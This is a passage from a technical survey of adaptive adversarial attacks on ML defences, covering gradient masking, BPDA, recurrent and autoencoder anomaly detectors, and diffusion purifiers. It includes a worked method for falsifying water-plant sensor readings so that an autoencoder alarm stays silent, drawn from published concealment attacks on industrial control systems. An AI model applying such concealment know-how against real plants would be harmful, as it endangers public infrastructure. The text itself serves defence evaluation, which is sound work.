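So the denoiser barely changed the image and had removed hardly any of the adversarial examples, but its exact gradient was useless. Boytsov and colleagues aimed to document the effect and do not fully explain it, but a function can stay close to the identity while its slope varies widely. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. An attacker who follows its exact gradient will often go the wrong way, but will do fine by treating the function as the identity. With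 BaRT, however, exact gradients beat the identity by 15 percentage points. A differentiable stage therefore calls for both attacks, since the existence of a gradient does not determine which will work better.

This system showed signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did far better than the gradient attacks. Adding randomness hid most of this evidence. Boytsov and colleagues built a set of three such systems, with classifiers that had undergone some adversarial training, and picked one at random for each prediction. The set classified 94.4% of unaltered images correctly and 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Adding Square Attack lowered this only to 90.8%, a drop that an evaluator could easily overlook. But adversarial examples made on the classifiers alone, without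 the denoisers, reduced the set's accuracy to 18.2%. Because masking defeated the gradient attacks and randomness defeated the gradient-free one, a standard package containing both kinds of attack overstated the robustness by more than 70 percentage points.

### Systems with a stand-in already inside

Some recent systems include a stand-in because their designers needed one for training. This saves the attacker from having to find one, but it may not be good enough for an attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that works in two rounds. An ordinary classifier first labels each image in a batch. The system then averages the feature vectors for each label to get a prototype, blends it with a stored prototype for that class, and gives each image the label of the nearest blend. Choosing a label is a discrete step, so the built-in gradient uses the ordinary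 classifier's probabilities instead.

Wang identifies two problems with this gradient. First, it poorly matches the real forward step, which uses hard labels. BPDA is meant for this kind of problem. Second, the forward step is discontinuous. When a small change to an image flips its provisional label, the prototypes jump, and the gradient that the attacker just computed no longer applies. A better approximation of the gradient does not fix this. Wang therefore attacks two smoother systems and tests the resulting images on the real one. The first is the ordinary classifier alone, and the second is a version of the whole system that uses probabilities in both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues had found that using a stand-in for both passes weakens an attack, but Wang accepts the mismatch to avoid the discontinuity. Wang also runs Square Attack and reports the lowest accuracy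 that any of the attacks produces.

The stricter test led to a redesign. An earlier version used only the prototypes from the current batch and appeared robust until Wang found that the ordinary classifier was a perfect surrogate for attacking it. Adding the final version to four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models raised their robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points and lowered their accuracy on unaltered images by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The gains are provisional because a better surrogate than Wang's two could erase them. Changing one curve on the backward pass shifted Xu and colleagues' results by more than 70 points, and a far smaller effect would be enough here.

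## A recurrent network feeding an autoencoder

An attacker can compute exact gradients through almost all of some pipelines that look hard to differentiate. One example is an alarm system for a water plant. A recurrent neural network takes the last 20 reports from the plant's sensors and condenses them into a summary of a few numbers. An autoencoder trained to reproduce summaries of normal operation then produces its own version of the new summary. The system sounds an alarm if the difference between the two, called the reconstruction error, exceeds a threshold.

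Engineers often build anomaly detectors from recurrent networks and autoencoders. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) describes one that puts recurrent layers inside the autoencoder. Such detectors are attractive because they can learn from normal data alone, and examples of attacks are scarce. Erba, Taormina and colleagues point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) that these examples are hard to collect without damaging the plant.

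### Unrolling the recurrence

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory, its state, from each step to the next. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

Here xₜ is the sensor reading at step t, a sets how much of the old state carries over, and b is the weight of the new reading. The state starts at zero, and its value after 20 steps, h₂₀, is the summary. Real networks have many state values and usually pass each one through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

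This network's state feeds back into itself, and the chain rule does not apply directly to such a loop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by unrolling the network, which means writing out a separate copy of the update for each step. The loop becomes an ordinary chain of 20 layers that share the same weights, and the gradient can travel back from the last copy to the first. Engineers already train recurrent networks this way and call it backpropagation through time. The attacker only has to differentiate with respect to the readings instead of the weights.

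Papernot and colleagues tried the method on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't change them slightly, but the network represents each word as 128 numbers. The researchers used the signs of the gradient to choose a direction in which to change those numbers, then swapped the word for the dictionary word that best matched that direction. Changing about 9 words in an average review of 71 reversed the label of every one of the 2,000 training reviews. The network had memorised those reviews (it was right on 100% of them but only 78% of new ones), and the altered text did not have to make sense. One successful attack replaced the opening "I" of a negative review with "Excellent".

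A second experiment used synthetic sequences in which each output depended on the inputs one or two steps earlier. Papernot and colleagues used the Jacobian of the unrolled network to identify which inputs affected which outputs. By changing one value at step 4 and one at step 6, they altered an output at step 5 and another at step 8. They present this as an illustration and give no success rate, but it does show that the gradient remains usable across time steps.

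### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In the simple recurrence, the first reading goes through 19 further updates, each of which multiplies its contribution by a. Its influence on the summary is therefore a¹⁹·b, compared with b for the last reading.

| Value of a | Influence of first reading | Influence of last reading | Change in summary if all 20 readings rise by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002b | b | 0.02b |
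| 1 | b | b | 0.2b |
| 1.5 | 2,200b | b | 66b |

With a = 0.5, the gradient vanishes as it travels back, so the attacker should alter late readings. The last five account for 97% of the effect of changing all 20. To have the same effect as a change to the last reading, a change to the first would have to be about 524,000 times as large.

A derivative as small as 0.000002b does not stop PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, because PGD then uses only the derivative's sign. Over 200 time steps, the derivative for the first reading would be around 10⁻⁶⁰·b, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, but by then no realistic change to that reading would have any effect either.

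With a = 1.5, the gradient explodes. This does not hinder the attacker in a linear recurrence, because the derivative is the same everywhere. In a real network with squashing functions, a large derivative usually holds only over a tiny range. A step of 0.01 in the first reading would move the linear state by 22b, but the real units may flatten out long before that, so the next gradient can point in a quite different direction. The attack overshoots and becomes erratic. A system that magnifies a change 2,200 times is very sensitive, and an attacker who takes much smaller steps may be able to exploit it, but an evaluator might mistake the instability for robustness.

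Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are a popular design that reduces both problems during training. They add a memory cell whose contents can pass from step to step nearly unchanged, like setting *a* close to 1. The network that labelled film reviews was an LSTM. Because this design helps gradients pass through long sequences during training, it generally helps an attacker's gradient do so too.

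However, a small gradient can mean that the network is insensitive to a reading everywhere, or only near its current value. In the linear recurrence with a = 0.5, the derivative for the first reading is tiny at every possible input, so the network really is insensitive to that reading. But suppose a saturated unit outputs tanh(100x) and the reading x is 0.1. The output is almost exactly 1 and the derivative is only about 0.0000008, yet lowering x by 0.15 changes the output to almost exactly −1. This is gradient masking, because the gradient is accurate at the starting point but doesn't predict how the output changes across the rest of the budget. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by moving the reading to the edges of its budget and checking the output, or by computing gradients at several points in between.

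### What the autoencoder ignores

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses its input into a shorter code, and a decoder, which expands the code back to the original size. Training adjusts both until the output matches the input on normal data. Because the code is too short to describe every possible input, the network has to rely on patterns that normal inputs share, and it should do poorly at reproducing inputs that lack them.

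Let the plant's summary consist of two numbers, u for the tank level and v for the pressure, each computed from its own 20 readings with a = 0.5 and b = 1. Suppose that, on a suitable scale, the two are always equal in normal operation. The simplest autoencoder for such data stores their average, m = (u + v)/2, and decodes it as the pair (m, m). This is a linear projection, which moves any point to the nearest point on the line u = v. The reconstruction error is

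e = (u − m)² + (v − m)² = (u − v)²/2

Suppose every reading is 1, so that u and v are both 2, and the alarm threshold is 0.02. If an attacker raises all the level readings by 0.3, u becomes 2.6 and the error is 0.18, nine times the threshold. If the attacker also raises the pressure readings by 0.3, both numbers become 2.6 and the error is zero, so the alarm does not go off even though the tank appears much fuller than it is.

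The same holds in any number of dimensions. If P projects a summary h onto the learned subspace, the error is ‖h − Ph‖². Adding any vector w from that subspace to h leaves the error unchanged, because Pw = w and the two additions cancel. The gradient of the error is therefore zero in those directions, which correctly reflects the detector's insensitivity to such changes. This kind of insensitivity would protect a classifier, but it means the detector cannot notice the changes.

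The recurrent network adds more blind spots because it compresses 20 level readings into one number, u. Raising the last reading by 0.02 and lowering the one before it by 0.04 leaves u unchanged. The earliest readings affect u so little that they can take almost any value. Running the detector after every new reading limits the problem, because each reading is the latest one at some point. A detector that reconstructs the raw readings avoids the problem more directly, because it compares each reading with its reconstruction.

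Real autoencoders are non-linear, so the patterns they learn form a curved surface. They also tend to fit well only near their training data, and an attacker can't move along the surface indefinitely.

### Changing the outcome without raising the alarm

An attacker on this plant has two aims. Something has to change, for instance a pump controller has to act on a false tank level, and the alarm has to stay silent. If M measures the attacker's gain and θ is the threshold, the problem is to

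maximise M(x + δ) subject to e(x + δ) ≤ θ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A convenient way to handle the alarm is to subtract a penalty and maximise M − α·e, where the weight α balances the two aims. If α is too small, the attack sets off the alarm, and if it is too large, the attack achieves little. The gradient of the penalty needs the derivative of the error with respect to the level reading at step k, which the chain rule gives exactly:

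∂e/∂xₖ = (u − v) · b · a²⁰⁻ᵏ

The factor u − v comes from the autoencoder and the rest from the recurrence. The alarm jumps from "off" to "on", so it has no usable derivative, but the attacker doesn't need BPDA to get around this. The error is continuous, so the attacker can optimize it directly and then check which side of the threshold it falls on.

An attack meant to cause a false alarm makes no progress if it starts exactly at perfectly normal data, where u = v, because the error is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. PGD's random starting point solves this minor problem.

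How much the alarm constrains the attacker depends on which sensors the attacker controls. If the attacker controls both, the penalty doesn't limit the attack. If the attacker controls only the level sensor, u can differ from v by at most 0.2, which limits a uniform shift in the level readings to 0.1. This limit is real protection that doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, use an objective of the same form against classifiers of time series. They worked on this because changes too small to see in a photograph often stand out as jagged artefacts in a plotted signal. Their attack maximises

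L(f(x), y) − α·log D(x)

where L is the classifier's loss and D(x) is the score that a second network gives to the possibility that x has been tampered with. They train this second network on strong attacks first, then cut the strength by a fifth and train again for as long as it still spots more than 90% of cases correctly. Across six datasets and four kinds of classifier, one of them recurrent, they report a better balance between fooling the classifier and escaping detection than the alternatives achieved. Their detector is a trained discriminator and not an autoencoder, but a differentiable reconstruction error could take its place in the formula.

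### Attacks on reconstructions

Early research suggested that autoencoders might make such a pipeline harder to attack. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to alter an image slightly so that the autoencoder would reconstruct a different one. Most of their tests used variational autoencoders, whose code is a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. They found this attack much harder than fooling a classifier. Changes large enough to mislead a classifier left the reconstruction essentially unchanged, and every improvement in the attack required a proportional increase in distortion.

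Their best results came from attacking the code. They searched for a small change d that minimised

Δ(z_a, z_t) + C·‖d‖

where z_a is the code of the altered image, z_t is the code of the target image, Δ measures the difference between them, and C sets the price of distortion. Attacking the output directly only blurred it. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, had the opposite experience with what appears to be a similar attack on the output, which they found very successful. The blurring may therefore have been a weakness of one implementation.

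Much of this resistance may not carry over to an alarm. An attacker needs to get thousands of output values right to make the autoencoder rebuild a chosen image, but only needs to get one number below a threshold to evade an alarm. Tabacof and colleagues also found that classifiers' raw scores respond to distortion just as proportionally as an autoencoder's output. Attacks on classifiers succeed suddenly because the last step converts those scores into probabilities. A threshold on the reconstruction error creates a similar sudden change, so a gradual rise or fall in the error can still flip the decision.

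Recurrence seemed to make autoencoders even more resistant. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) tested DRAW, a recurrent autoencoder that builds up an image over several steps. They scored resistance from 0 to 100 by measuring how close an attack came to its target across a range of distortions. Under attacks on the code, DRAW scored between 71 and 97 with 16 steps, depending on the dataset and whether it used attention. With one step it scored between 9 and 36, about the same as the non-recurrent autoencoders, which scored between 18 and 35.

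This large difference could mean that the 16-step version has fewer adversarial examples, or only that its gradient is worse. The attack had to follow the gradient back through all 16 steps, which probably made the gradient less reliable.

In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that standard attacks make some autoencoders look more robust than they are, because the gradient fades as it passes back through layers that shrink some directions almost to nothing. Their remedy, GRILL, maximises the product of the change in the final output and the sum of the changes at all the intermediate layers. The gradient of this product has a separate term for each layer, and a term that starts at an early layer doesn't have to pass back through the later ones.

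On DiffAE, an autoencoder with one severely shrinking layer, GRILL caused 14% to 16% more distortion than the strongest standard attack. On two of the three autoencoders with milder shrinkage, it did about as well as existing attacks, and on the third it did up to 13% better. Against a defence that adjusts the code before decoding, GRILL beat the strongest standard attack by up to 102% on one model but gained nothing on another.

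In a purely linear network, a layer that shrinks the gradient shrinks the effect of the input by the same factor, so GRILL should have little to recover. Its gains therefore suggest that the networks it was tested on behave more like the saturated unit, where the output barely responds to a tiny change but does respond to a larger one within the budget. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not test DRAW, so DRAW's high scores could be partly real.

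### Attacks on recurrent detectors

Malware detection provides some of the clearest evidence that recurrent networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. A recurrent network can classify a program by the sequence of requests the program makes to the operating system. Hu and Tan (2018), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN Based Malware Detection Algorithms*, attacked six LSTM detectors whose weights and architecture they treated as unknown. They only inserted requests, because removing one might stop the malware from working.

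They trained a substitute network to copy the detector's decisions and a generator to choose which requests to insert. Choosing a request is a discrete step, so they smoothed it during training to let gradients pass from the substitute to the generator. On programs that neither network had seen, the detectors caught between 91% and 94% of the malware before the attack and between 0.5% and 3% after it. The generator had a generous budget of up to one added request after every original one, although the training penalised long additions.

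Detectors that watch sensors also fail, often by raising too many alarms. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) ran FGSM and PGD on three of them, changing each reading by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. The F1 score, a combined measure of missed anomalies and false alarms, fell from 0.89 to 0.49 for MSCRED, a recurrent encoder–decoder. For another detector, used by the Korean Aerospace Research Institute to monitor a satellite, prediction errors stayed above the alarm threshold throughout the attack. Its developers reproduced the result on the deployed system.

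Tariq and colleagues report that MSCRED labelled everything an anomaly under attack. This is hard to reconcile with the F1 score, because only about 1% of that dataset is anomalous and a detector that flags all of it should score about 0.02. The anomaly scores, which they describe as always above the threshold, are better evidence than the F1 score. The anomaly scores show that the attacker can raise the error at will, which is easier than hiding a real anomaly by keeping the error low.

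No known study tests the exact pipeline in this section, in which an autoencoder reconstructs a recurrent network's summary. *Multivariate Time-series Anomaly Detection via Graph Attention Network* (2020) introduced the most similar model that has been tested, MTAD-GAT, which feeds a recurrent layer's output to a variational autoencoder and, in parallel, to a network that forecasts the next readings. In tests by Tariq and colleagues, PGD cut MTAD-GAT's F1 score from 0.95 to 0.69 on data from a Mars rover and from 0.999 to 0.67 on data from computer servers. The gradient evidently passed through both stages, as expected from the chain rule.

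Results vary with the attack and how much it may change the input. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) tested several gradient attacks on intrusion detectors for car networks, including LSTMs. Some attacks that made tiny changes had almost no effect, while the most damaging attack lowered a detection score by 0.42, to 0.13.

### Hiding a real attack from a water plant's detector

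Erba and colleagues studied the harder task of preventing an alarm. Their attacker has already tampered with the plant, for example by switching a pump, and falsifies sensor readings to hide the consequences. The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal readings. It averages the reconstruction error over a short window to reduce false alarms, and its threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data. The attacker's budget limits which sensors they can falsify but not how much they can change each reading, so the changes need not be small in the usual sense.

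They compared three methods:

- **Replay.** The attacker plays back readings recorded during normal operation a few days earlier.
- **Iterative search.** The attacker knows the detector, finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, and keeps any that lower the error.
- **A learned forger.** The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings, without access to the detector, and uses it to turn suspicious readings into plausible ones.

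None of the three uses the detector's gradient. The table gives the detector's recall (the share of attacked time steps it flags) when the attacker can falsify every sensor.

| Plant | No concealment | Replay | Iterative search | Learned forger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 43 sensors | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Real testbed, 82 sensors | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Replay works perfectly on the simulated plant because the replayed readings are genuine earlier readings that agree with one another. When the attacker could replay only some of the sensors, recall rose above its original 0.60 because the replayed readings no longer matched the unaltered ones. It fell only once the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. The same mismatch occurs in the two-number example when the attacker moves u but not v. The other two methods choose values that fit the remaining sensors, so they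 kept working with partial control. On the real testbed, an attacker who controlled only the sensors connected to one industrial controller used iterative search to reduce recall to 0.12.

The learned forger also worked against an LSTM detector, which was more vulnerable than the autoencoder. In a live trial on the testbed, the autoencoder detected four of five physical manipulations without concealment and none with it. Erba and colleagues simulated the falsified readings instead of breaking into the plant's network, but computing them took only a few milliseconds.

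They argue that adversarial training can't help such a detector, because it learns only from normal data and has no examples of the "under attack" class. This may be too pessimistic, since a defender can generate disturbances artificially. *ARTA* (2026) trains an LSTM autoencoder together with a generator that disturbs a few parts of its input, and the combination detects anomalies better than the autoencoder alone. This doesn't yet show that the detector would survive an attacker who knows the defence. *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) proposed an earlier defence for autoencoder detectors, but Tariq and colleagues object that several of the rival detectors in its tests scored far below their published results.

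Autoencoder detectors have done better against poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that one for a water-treatment plant withstood all ten poisoning attacks tried on it. That is little evidence that it would resist readings falsified after training, because the attacker can then look for values the detector already accepts.

Adding rules that the learned patterns leave out is a more direct way to shrink the blind spot. *Logic-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) expresses such rules in a formal language for signals, for instance that when one sensor reaches a certain level, another must follow within a set time. It uses the rules to repair sensor data before a forecast and to correct the forecast afterwards, and reports lower errors under both gradient-based and adaptive attacks. In the water plant, a rule tying the tank level to the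 measured inflow would catch the attacker who raises level and pressure together, unless the attacker can also falsify the inflow.

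## Models that clean the input before classification

An autoencoder can also repair an input instead of flagging it. In a purification defence, a generative or compression model reconstructs each input, and an ordinary classifier labels the reconstruction. Designers hope the model keeps the picture's content and removes the attacker's change. Purification is popular because it works with an existing classifier, whereas adversarial training requires retraining the classifier and protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in that training.

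Purification stops most oblivious attacks because they rely on precise changes that look like noise. A model trained to generate natural images is unlikely to reproduce a faint pattern of pixel shifts. In the linear score of 10,000 inputs, shifting every input by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score adds 3, twice the 1.5 needed to flip the decision. A cleaner that removes 90% of each shift cuts the increase to 0.3, and the attack fails. But an attacker who knows about the cleaner can look for a different change that survives it.

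### Early cleaners and the attacks on them

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found both a benefit and a flaw in this approach. They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals and to leave ordinary digits unchanged. Adversarial examples had fooled four classifiers almost every time, but cleaning them with the autoencoder first cut the error rates to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder was trained on examples made against a different classifier.

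Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and classifier as one network and backpropagated through both to produce new adversarial examples. The average distortion needed fell from between 0.084 and 0.098 for the classifiers alone to between 0.038 and 0.051 for the combined networks. The autoencoder had repaired the classifiers' known weaknesses but introduced worse ones. Gu and Rigazio suggest that this happened because it was trained without regard to the classification task. They report the same flaw in a standard denoising autoencoder, which learns only from random noise and had removed adversarial changes almost as well. They then dropped the autoencoder and trained the classifier with a penalty on each layer's sensitivity, which raised the average distortion needed to between 0.102 and 0.107.

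Later designers used more elaborate cleaners, and adaptive attacks undid much of the gain each time. MagNet (2017) used autoencoders to reject unusual inputs and pull the rest towards normal data. It relied partly on the attacker not knowing which autoencoders it used. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, built examples that fooled those, and found that the examples also fooled MagNet with only slightly larger changes.

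PixelDefend used a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and adjusted images towards values with a higher predicted probability. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% with BPDA, using the identity function in place of the cleaning step when computing gradients. Defense-GAN replaced each digit with the closest image that a trained generator could produce. It kept 55% accuracy under attack, though largely because its search for the closest image was inexact.

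### How diffusion purification works

Since 2022, many purifiers have used diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the possibly altered image instead:

1. Shrink the image slightly towards grey and add random noise, so that x becomes √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·z, where z is standard random noise and ᾱ sets how much of the image remains.
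2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise in the result.
3. Remove a small part of the estimated noise, add a little fresh noise, and repeat. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 of these steps, against about 1,000 for generating a picture from nothing.
4. Classify the cleaned image.

With the usual noise schedule, ᾱ is about 0.9 after 100 steps, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels. This is about five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the attacker's change.

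The noise hides the attacker's change at each individual pixel, but not across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8 levels makes a change with a Euclidean length of about 440 levels. The noise has a standard deviation of 41 levels along the direction of that change, so the change is about ten standard deviations long. Whether it affects the final label depends on how the diffusion model processes it.

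The designer must also choose how much noise to add. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that more noise raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images, because noise destroys details that the classifier needs. They argue that DiffPure's diffusion model is poorly suited to purification because it was trained to recover clean images from noisy copies of them, not from noisy adversarial images. Their alternative, ADBM, is trained on adversarial examples and gained 4.4 percentage points on average.

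### Why the identity fails as a stand-in

BPDA broke PixelDefend by treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. A purified image looks much like the original, but a good purifier suppresses many small changes to its input, so its gradient differs from the identity's.

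The water plant's autoencoder shows the problem in two dimensions. It replaces both numbers in a pair (u, v) with their average, m. Suppose a classifier then scores the cleaned pair (m, m) as its first number minus 0.8 times its second. The classifier's gradient is (1, −0.8), so an attacker who treats the autoencoder as the identity raises u by 0.03 and lowers v by 0.03. This leaves the average, and therefore the score, unchanged.

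The exact gradient includes the autoencoder's Jacobian, in which every entry is ½. Multiplying by it turns (1, −0.8) into (0.1, 0.1), so the attacker raises both numbers. This raises m by 0.03 and the score by 0.006. Without the autoencoder, the attacker could have raised the score by 0.054. The autoencoder therefore protects the classifier by cutting the largest possible effect to a ninth, but the protection looks complete when an attack replaces the Jacobian with the identity.

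A diffusion purifier does something similar across thousands of dimensions. The classifier's gradient mostly points toward fine, noise-like changes, which the purifier removes. BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient with the identity, which carries no information about which changes would survive. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, allowing pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Its accuracy was 81.40% under BPDA and 45.83% under an attack that used the exact gradient. Boytsov and colleagues found the opposite with the denoiser they built. An attack using the identity broke it, but one using the exact gradient did not.

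### Recovering the exact gradient

Few early tests of diffusion purifiers used the exact gradient, mainly because computing it takes so much memory. Each denoising step is a complete pass through a large network, and backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every layer at every step, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried ordinary backpropagation on a single CIFAR-10 image with a purifier that takes 1,500 steps, and it ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

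The gradient is also noisy because the purifier draws new random numbers on every run, so the attacker needs EOT to average the gradient over many runs. DiffPure calls its diffusion network 100 times per run, so an attack with 100 PGD steps and 20 runs per step needs 200,000 forward passes through the network for one image, plus the backward passes.

Researchers therefore looked for less demanding approximations. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by running the denoising process in reverse while solving a second equation, and so avoids storing the intermediate values. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) notes that the method is exact in theory but depends in practice on the numerical solver, which sometimes performs badly. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee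 and Kim (2023) questioned whether the standard attacks suited purifiers, since researchers had mostly developed them to test adversarial training. Their alternative computes the gradient from a surrogate with fewer denoising steps.

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient by trading memory for time:

1. Run the whole purification forwards, but store only the image and the random noise at each step. Discard the network's intermediate values.
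2. Classify the cleaned image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
3. Take the stored image from just before the last denoising step. Rerun that one step with the same noise, this time keeping the intermediate values, and backpropagate the gradient through it.
4. Discard those values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original input.

Checkpointing applies the chain rule one Jacobian at a time, so the computer holds the intermediate values of only one step at once. The stored images and noise still accumulate, but for 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image they take up only about 2.5 megabytes. In tests by Du and colleagues, memory use stayed constant and computing time doubled. On their hardware, an attack on DiffPure took 18 minutes per image with checkpointing, 23 with the adjoint method and 4 with Lee and Kim's surrogate.

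Checkpointing is easy to get wrong, however. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, a rounding difference made the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random runs, or left out part of the path from input to output. None of these faults produces an error message, but they weaken the attack and so make the defence look better. Du and colleagues checked their own code against ordinary backpropagation, and the gradients agreed to about one part in a million.

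### How much accuracy survives

Du and colleagues attacked three purifiers on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. Each attack had a budget of 8 brightness levels and ran for 100 steps, with 20 random runs per step. They judged each altered image by averaging the classifier's scores over 50 fresh purifications. The last column of the table shows results for a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

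| Purifier | Unaltered images | BPDA with identity | Exact gradient, PGD | Exact gradient, adjusted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 42.75% |
| A second diffusion purifier | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based purifier | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 6.08% |

Du and colleagues contrast DiffPure's 42.75% accuracy under their exact-gradient attack with the 70.64% that its designers reported using the adjoint method. The two figures come from different images and different attack code, so the gradient may not explain the whole 28-point gap. When Du and colleagues reran the adjoint attack, DiffPure kept 91.67% accuracy. They report using 100 images for that test, but the percentages are possible only with 60 images or a multiple of 60. Samples that small are unreliable. On one set of 60 images, their exact-gradient attack left DiffPure with 57%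 accuracy on average, compared with 42% on the full 510. Even with 510 images, the margin of error is about four points either way.

Comparisons that ran both attacks on the same images support the main finding. On one set of 510 images, an attack using Lee and Kim's surrogate left accuracy at 50.59%, about nine points higher than an attack using the exact gradient. Li and colleagues also used a single set of images to measure the 36-point difference between BPDA and the exact gradient, and doubling either the attack steps or the random runs did not lower accuracy further.

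Three separate teams also measured similar accuracy for DiffPure under attack when a single purification decides the label: 45.69% (Du and colleagues), 45.83% (Li and colleagues) and 48.05% (Kassis and colleagues). That is about the same as the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, and well below the roughly 65% that *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists for newer adversarially trained networks. DiffPure does slightly better than those newer networks on unaltered images.

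The remaining accuracy does not seem to come from the length of the denoising chain. *DiffAttack* (2023) found purifiers with a short diffusion process more vulnerable, and suggested this was because their gradients are easier to compute. But a shorter process usually means less added noise too. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by fixing the amount of noise and varying only the number of denoising steps, using a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way. Accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. Since the gradient of a one-step purifier takes little compute, the long chain had made DiffPure harder to test without making it more robust.

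### Counting success against a random defence

If a purifier is random, the same altered image may be misclassified on one run and classified correctly on the next, so the system's robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts the runs. Suppose 10% of an image's purified copies get the wrong label. A test that purifies the image once will usually count it as safe. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one success, the system withstands the attack with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the system purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, it will almost always label the image correctly.

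Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under attack was 17.19% when even one error in ten purifications counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% under a majority vote. The figures for a second diffusion purifier were 7.03% and 16.8%. Kassis and colleagues argue that the stricter measure suits systems such as spam filters, where an attacker can keep resubmitting the same input. A login system that blocks a user after a few failures gives the attacker fewer chances.

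The stricter measure can also overstate an attack's success. If an evaluator checks the image at every step of the attack and stops at the first error, some of the errors will be due to chance and would not recur. Du and colleagues tested for this by rerunning the *DiffAttack* method and averaging the results over 50 new purifications of each image. Accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original paper. Kassis and colleagues' majority vote and Du and colleagues' averaging are less sensitive to chance, and they give similar results for DiffPure, 39.45% and 42.75%.

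Researchers disagree about whether randomness also disrupts the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random runs can leave the attacker without a useful direction, and they propose concentrating on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, it beat the ordinary attack by three images out of 256 on DiffPure and did clearly worse on the other purifier. They conclude that accurate gradients are enough, because the attack can steer the diffusion model into producing an image that the classifier mislabels.

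*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests these defences against an attacker who knows the purifier's random numbers in advance. It concludes that the defences depend on randomness to avoid the attacker's direction and cannot remove adversarial changes. This may be too harsh, because a real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so the randomness still provides protection. Relying on randomness does mean that the protection weakens with every extra attempt the attacker gets.

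Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that changes groups of neighbouring pixels together, since purifiers remove smooth changes less easily than fine noise. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The attack limits changes by perceived similarity instead of an ℓ∞ budget, so some pixels can change by more than 8 levels. These results therefore do not contradict the figures near 40%, which hold only within the ℓ∞ budget.

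### Purifiers with gradients inside them

Some purifiers clean an image by following a gradient of their own. The energy-based purifier in the table gives each image an energy, U(x), which is low for natural-looking images, and takes 1,500 small steps of the form

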